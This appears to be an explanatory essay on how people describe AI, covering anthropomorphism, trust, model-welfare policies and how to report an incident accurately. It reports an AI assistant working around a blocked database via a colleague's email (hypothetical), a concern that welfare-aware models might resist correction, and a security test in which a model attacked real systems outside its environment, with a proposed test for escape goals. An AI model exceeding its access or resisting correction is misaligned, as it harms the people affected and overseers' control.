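Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations including the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. They report that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. This may help campaigners, but the most worrying messages may not be the most informative.

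Neither study separated the effect of the danger from the effect of how the message described AI. Someone warning about extinction can describe a machine that craves power, or explain that a system might acquire resources because they help with almost any task. Researchers could test both versions to see whether the second is as persuasive and whether its readers describe the argument more accurately afterwards.

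### The costs of each mistake

People who attribute too much to AI may trust it when they should not, and the danger seems to come mainly from overrating its competence. In the study of trust by Colombatto and colleagues, people who attributed more knowledge and reasoning to ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice, but people who attributed more feelings to it were not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave in which 1,372 people could consult an AI on tricky reasoning problems. When the AI gave faulty advice, participants did worse than people without an AI, and consulting it made them more confident even when it misled them. Shaw and Nave did not test whether a human-like manner made this worse. A chatbot that regularly denies having feelings could still mislead people just as much about medicine.

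Attributing feelings to AI can harm users in other ways. Laestadius and colleagues studied 582 posts about mental health by users of the companion app Replika. Some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot's emotional needs, and occasionally put those needs before their own. The posts don't show how often this happens.

People who attribute too little agency to an AI system may fail to anticipate what it will do. Suppose an office manager thinks of an AI assistant as a search box. She blocks its access to one database and assumes it can no longer get the information stored there. If the assistant is pursuing a goal, it may look for the same information in a colleague's email. Someone who expected it to work around obstacles would have checked what else it could access.

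The historian Yuval Harari told an interviewer that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent* replies that it is a tool, and warns that the choice of description affects how people govern it. But the two descriptions are compatible. A guard dog has goals and finds its own ways to reach them, and its owner is still responsible if it bites someone. Calling an AI system a tool helps remind people that a company is responsible for it, but is a poor way to predict what the system will do when it meets an obstacle.

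People can take precautions before settling these questions. Suppose a company could spend £10,000 to restrict what its assistant can reach, and this would prevent a £1 million loss if the assistant were going to exceed its instructions. By the same cost threshold as for the forager and the rustling grass, the restriction is worth it if the chance that the assistant would exceed its instructions is above 1%. A company that puts the chance at 3% should restrict the assistant, and can honestly tell the public that the assistant will probably stay within its instructions. The company doesn't need to exaggerate the chance or claim that the assistant has a mind.

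### Protecting models from abuse

The same reasoning can apply to whether AI has feelings, but people disagree about the consequences of being wrong as well as how likely it is that AI has them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban, effective in November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Business Standard reported that the ban covers only extreme cases and leaves users free to get frustrated, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning they matter for their own sake.

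Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December that he also called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

The first objection is about how likely it is that a model can suffer. If the chance is small but real, a ban that barely affects ordinary users could still be justified, just as the company's restriction was. Someone who puts the chance at zero will see no benefit to the models. The second objection is about the consequences of being wrong, and it would matter even if models could suffer. If concern for models' welfare made the models resist correction, a false alarm would do serious harm, and the case for precaution would be much weaker.

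The second objection is stronger against some measures than others. A rule about how users may behave does not require a developer to teach a model anything about its own importance. Some risk remains, because models might still learn about the rule from their training data. Developers could test whether this makes a model harder to correct.

Announcing a policy like this also affects public beliefs. People rated imagined AI systems as more conscious when experts endorsed the idea, so some may take the ban as a sign that Anthropic thinks its models can suffer. A company that acts on a small probability should say that it is small and that nobody knows how to measure it. Otherwise, users who feel guilty about closing a chat window may think experts agree with them.

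### Rewriting "the AI wanted to escape"

Suppose a journalist is writing about the most serious of the incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems during security tests, and drafts the headline "The AI wanted to escape". The words "wanted to escape" present getting out as the model's goal, and many readers will imagine that it felt trapped. A more accurate account would be:

During a security test by Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos 5 acted against real systems outside the test environment. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. When Anthropic reran the incident with added signs that the systems were real, the model often carried on, but it gave up that line of attack whenever it was told outright that they were real. This suggests that the model was pursuing its assigned task recklessly. Anthropic found no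 sign that it had any other goal.

Readers of this version learn what the model did, under what conditions, and how the investigators chose between explanations. They also learn about the configuration error, which the headline leaves out, and that Anthropic was investigating its own product.

The journalist could test the original headline by asking what else a model would do if its goal were to escape. If investigators gave it a task it could easily finish inside the test environment, a model with that goal should still look for a way out, while a model whose only goal was to finish the task should stay. If the model kept leaving for no reason connected with the task, "it was trying to get out" would be a fair description, but the behavior still wouldn't be evidence that the model felt trapped.

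A headline can't include all this, but it can still be accurate, as in "Anthropic's AI attacked real systems while trying to complete a security test". The evidence justifies keeping the word "trying".
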